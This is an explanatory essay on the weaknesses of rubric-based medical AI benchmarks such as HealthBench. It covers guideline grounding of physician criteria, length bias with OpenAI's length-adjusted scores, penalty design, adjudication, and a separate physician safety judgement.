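Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench risks turning regional habits and personal quirks into a standard, because its criteria record what physicians think. The researchers see the greatest risk in low- and middle-income countries, since guidelines there may differ and the benchmark has few cases of neglected tropical diseases.

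If the parent in the fever example lives in a region with malaria, the most important advice may be to have the child tested for it promptly. A physician who has never worked in such a region could easily leave this out, and a colleague from the same hospital would probably approve her rubric.

Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline, so that anyone can find the criteria to update when the guideline changes. They would use GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, to give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. The scheme would also have rules for departing from a guideline when the context calls for it.

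Other teams have built parts of this. *GAPS* (2025) generates its criteria automatically from guidelines and similarly criticizes HealthBench because people weighted its criteria without explaining why one matters more than another. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents, with one conversation for each, so the method can work on a large scale. But the documents span ten years and several countries, and someone still has to decide which recommendation applies to a given patient.

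An audit suggests that physicians' criteria already follow guidelines fairly closely. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines:

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
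| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not a clinical criterion, such as one about formatting | 150 |

Guidelines support 89% of the 985 clinical criteria. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did most of the comparison between criteria and guidelines, with manual checks. The audit allows for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, so nearly all of the 28 contradictions it found could be the model's mistakes. Even a real contradiction doesn't prove the physician wrong, since she may know of newer evidence.

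The audit only partly addresses the criticism by Mutisya and colleagues, because they criticised the original HealthBench and because a criterion can match one country's guideline and be wrong in another. Their proposal is also limited, since guidelines can settle which drug to use but not whether an answer is clear enough for a frightened parent or complete enough to be helpful. Borgohain and Mariathas count most of HealthBench's consensus criteria as requiring value judgements like these.

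### Longer answers meet more criteria

A chatbot can also raise its rubric score by writing more, since extra text usually loses points only if it triggers a penalty. Physicians tend to write much less. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the experts' reference answers average 94 words, while typical model answers have 200 to 500.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that long answers can raise scores artificially and reports HealthBench results adjusted for length. To find the size of the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench, every 500 characters beyond that cost 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain at the same rate:

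adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.1's answers average 4,222 characters, so it loses 2.99 × 2,222/500, or 13.3 points. It drops from the highest score of five models to the lowest:

| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
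| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

Before scores are adjusted for length, the five models rank in the same order by score as by response length. Five models are too few to show that length caused the whole ranking, but OpenAI's experiments with verbosity settings show that length does affect scores. The penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on the HealthBench Hard subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. It is 0.20 on the version that uses only consensus criteria, probably because all five models already score 94 or more and have little room to improve.

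The length adjustment can also change which company's model ranks first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, applies the adjustment to two competitors' scores on HealthBench Professional. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and trails by 57.8 to 59.1 after it. Claude's deduction implies answers of about 5,500 characters, compared with 3,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated the penalty from its own models, so it may be too large or too small for Anthropic's.

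A fixed penalty for length also applies equally to padding and useful detail. If a long answer scores well because it explains how to use an inhaler correctly, the adjustment takes away points it deserved. The adjustment also barely penalizes errors. The sentence recommending 1,000 mg of paracetamol is 50 characters long, so the answer would lose 0.3 points for it.

Length is part of a wider complaint about style. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski reports a claim by the company OpenEvidence that HealthBench scores answers largely on arbitrary choices of style. OpenEvidence has an obvious interest in saying so, because its medical AI tool had done worse than general models in a published comparison, and the audit of HealthBench Professional classed only 13% of the criteria as non-clinical. The effect of length partly supports the claim, but overall judgements can have the same weakness,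 as the clinicians' choices on MedArena showed.

### Penalties, adjudication and a separate safety question

Benchmark designers can try to fix these problems within the rubric, for example by taking off points for dangerous advice, but the penalties have to be large. If the fever rubric also took off 8 points for a dangerous dose, the paracetamol answer would still score 10/18, or 56%. WHBench gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and takes off 5 for failing it, compared with 1 for poor formatting. It claims that a dangerous answer therefore can't score well, but such an answer could still earn up to 20 points from just four of the 23 criteria, including the main clinical conclusion and agreement with guidelines. Capping the score of any dangerous answer would be safer than taking off 5 points.

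Penalties also have to target mistakes the model actually makes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalty criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that useful penalties are hard to generate because they require anticipating the model's mistakes.

Farrow and colleagues added each of their 13 error types to the rubric as a criterion. The grader then caught 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. This is an optimistic test, since they told the grader exactly which types of error to look for. The grader also often flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended.

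Adjudication can remove contradictory criteria, but a language model can't fully replace physicians in doing it. In the Japanese project, a language model found some internal inconsistencies, but only the physicians noticed criteria that were clinically redundant or too detailed. Adjudication can also help after grading. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) doesn't treat a lower rubric score as proof of a clinical error, and says clinicians would have to examine the individual case to find out what went wrong.

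But adjudication doesn't make a rubric cover more. HealthBench Professional's rubrics went through adjudication, yet with only about two criteria per task, its scores barely differed between original answers and those with planted errors. The criteria seem mostly right, but most of the planted errors fall outside them.

The remaining option is to have the physician make an overall safety judgement after completing the rubric, by answering a question such as "Could following this answer harm the patient, for any reason?" Overall grades in medical examinations already seem to work this way when an examiner notices unsafe behaviour that the checklist doesn't cover. This judgement should appear beside the rubric score, because averaging the two would let many minor merits hide advice that would cause an overdose.

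Physicians won't always agree on whether an error would change diagnosis or treatment. Farrow and colleagues' reviewers, who had both versions of each answer, agreed in 69.2% of pairs. Chance agreement would be 68.4%, so kappa is only about 0.03, partly because the team had selected errors that were likely to matter. Excluding four types of error that affect treatment less directly, such as overconfidence and unnecessary urgency, raised agreement to 84%.

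A safety question should therefore work best for gross errors like the paracetamol dose, if the physician notices them. Software could help by pointing to suspicious sentences. Farrow and colleagues had a program split answers into claims and search for evidence on each. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, the program flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were real mistakes. A physician would have to sort through the flags, but checking one sentence about paracetamol against a dosing table takes much less time than verifying a whole answer.
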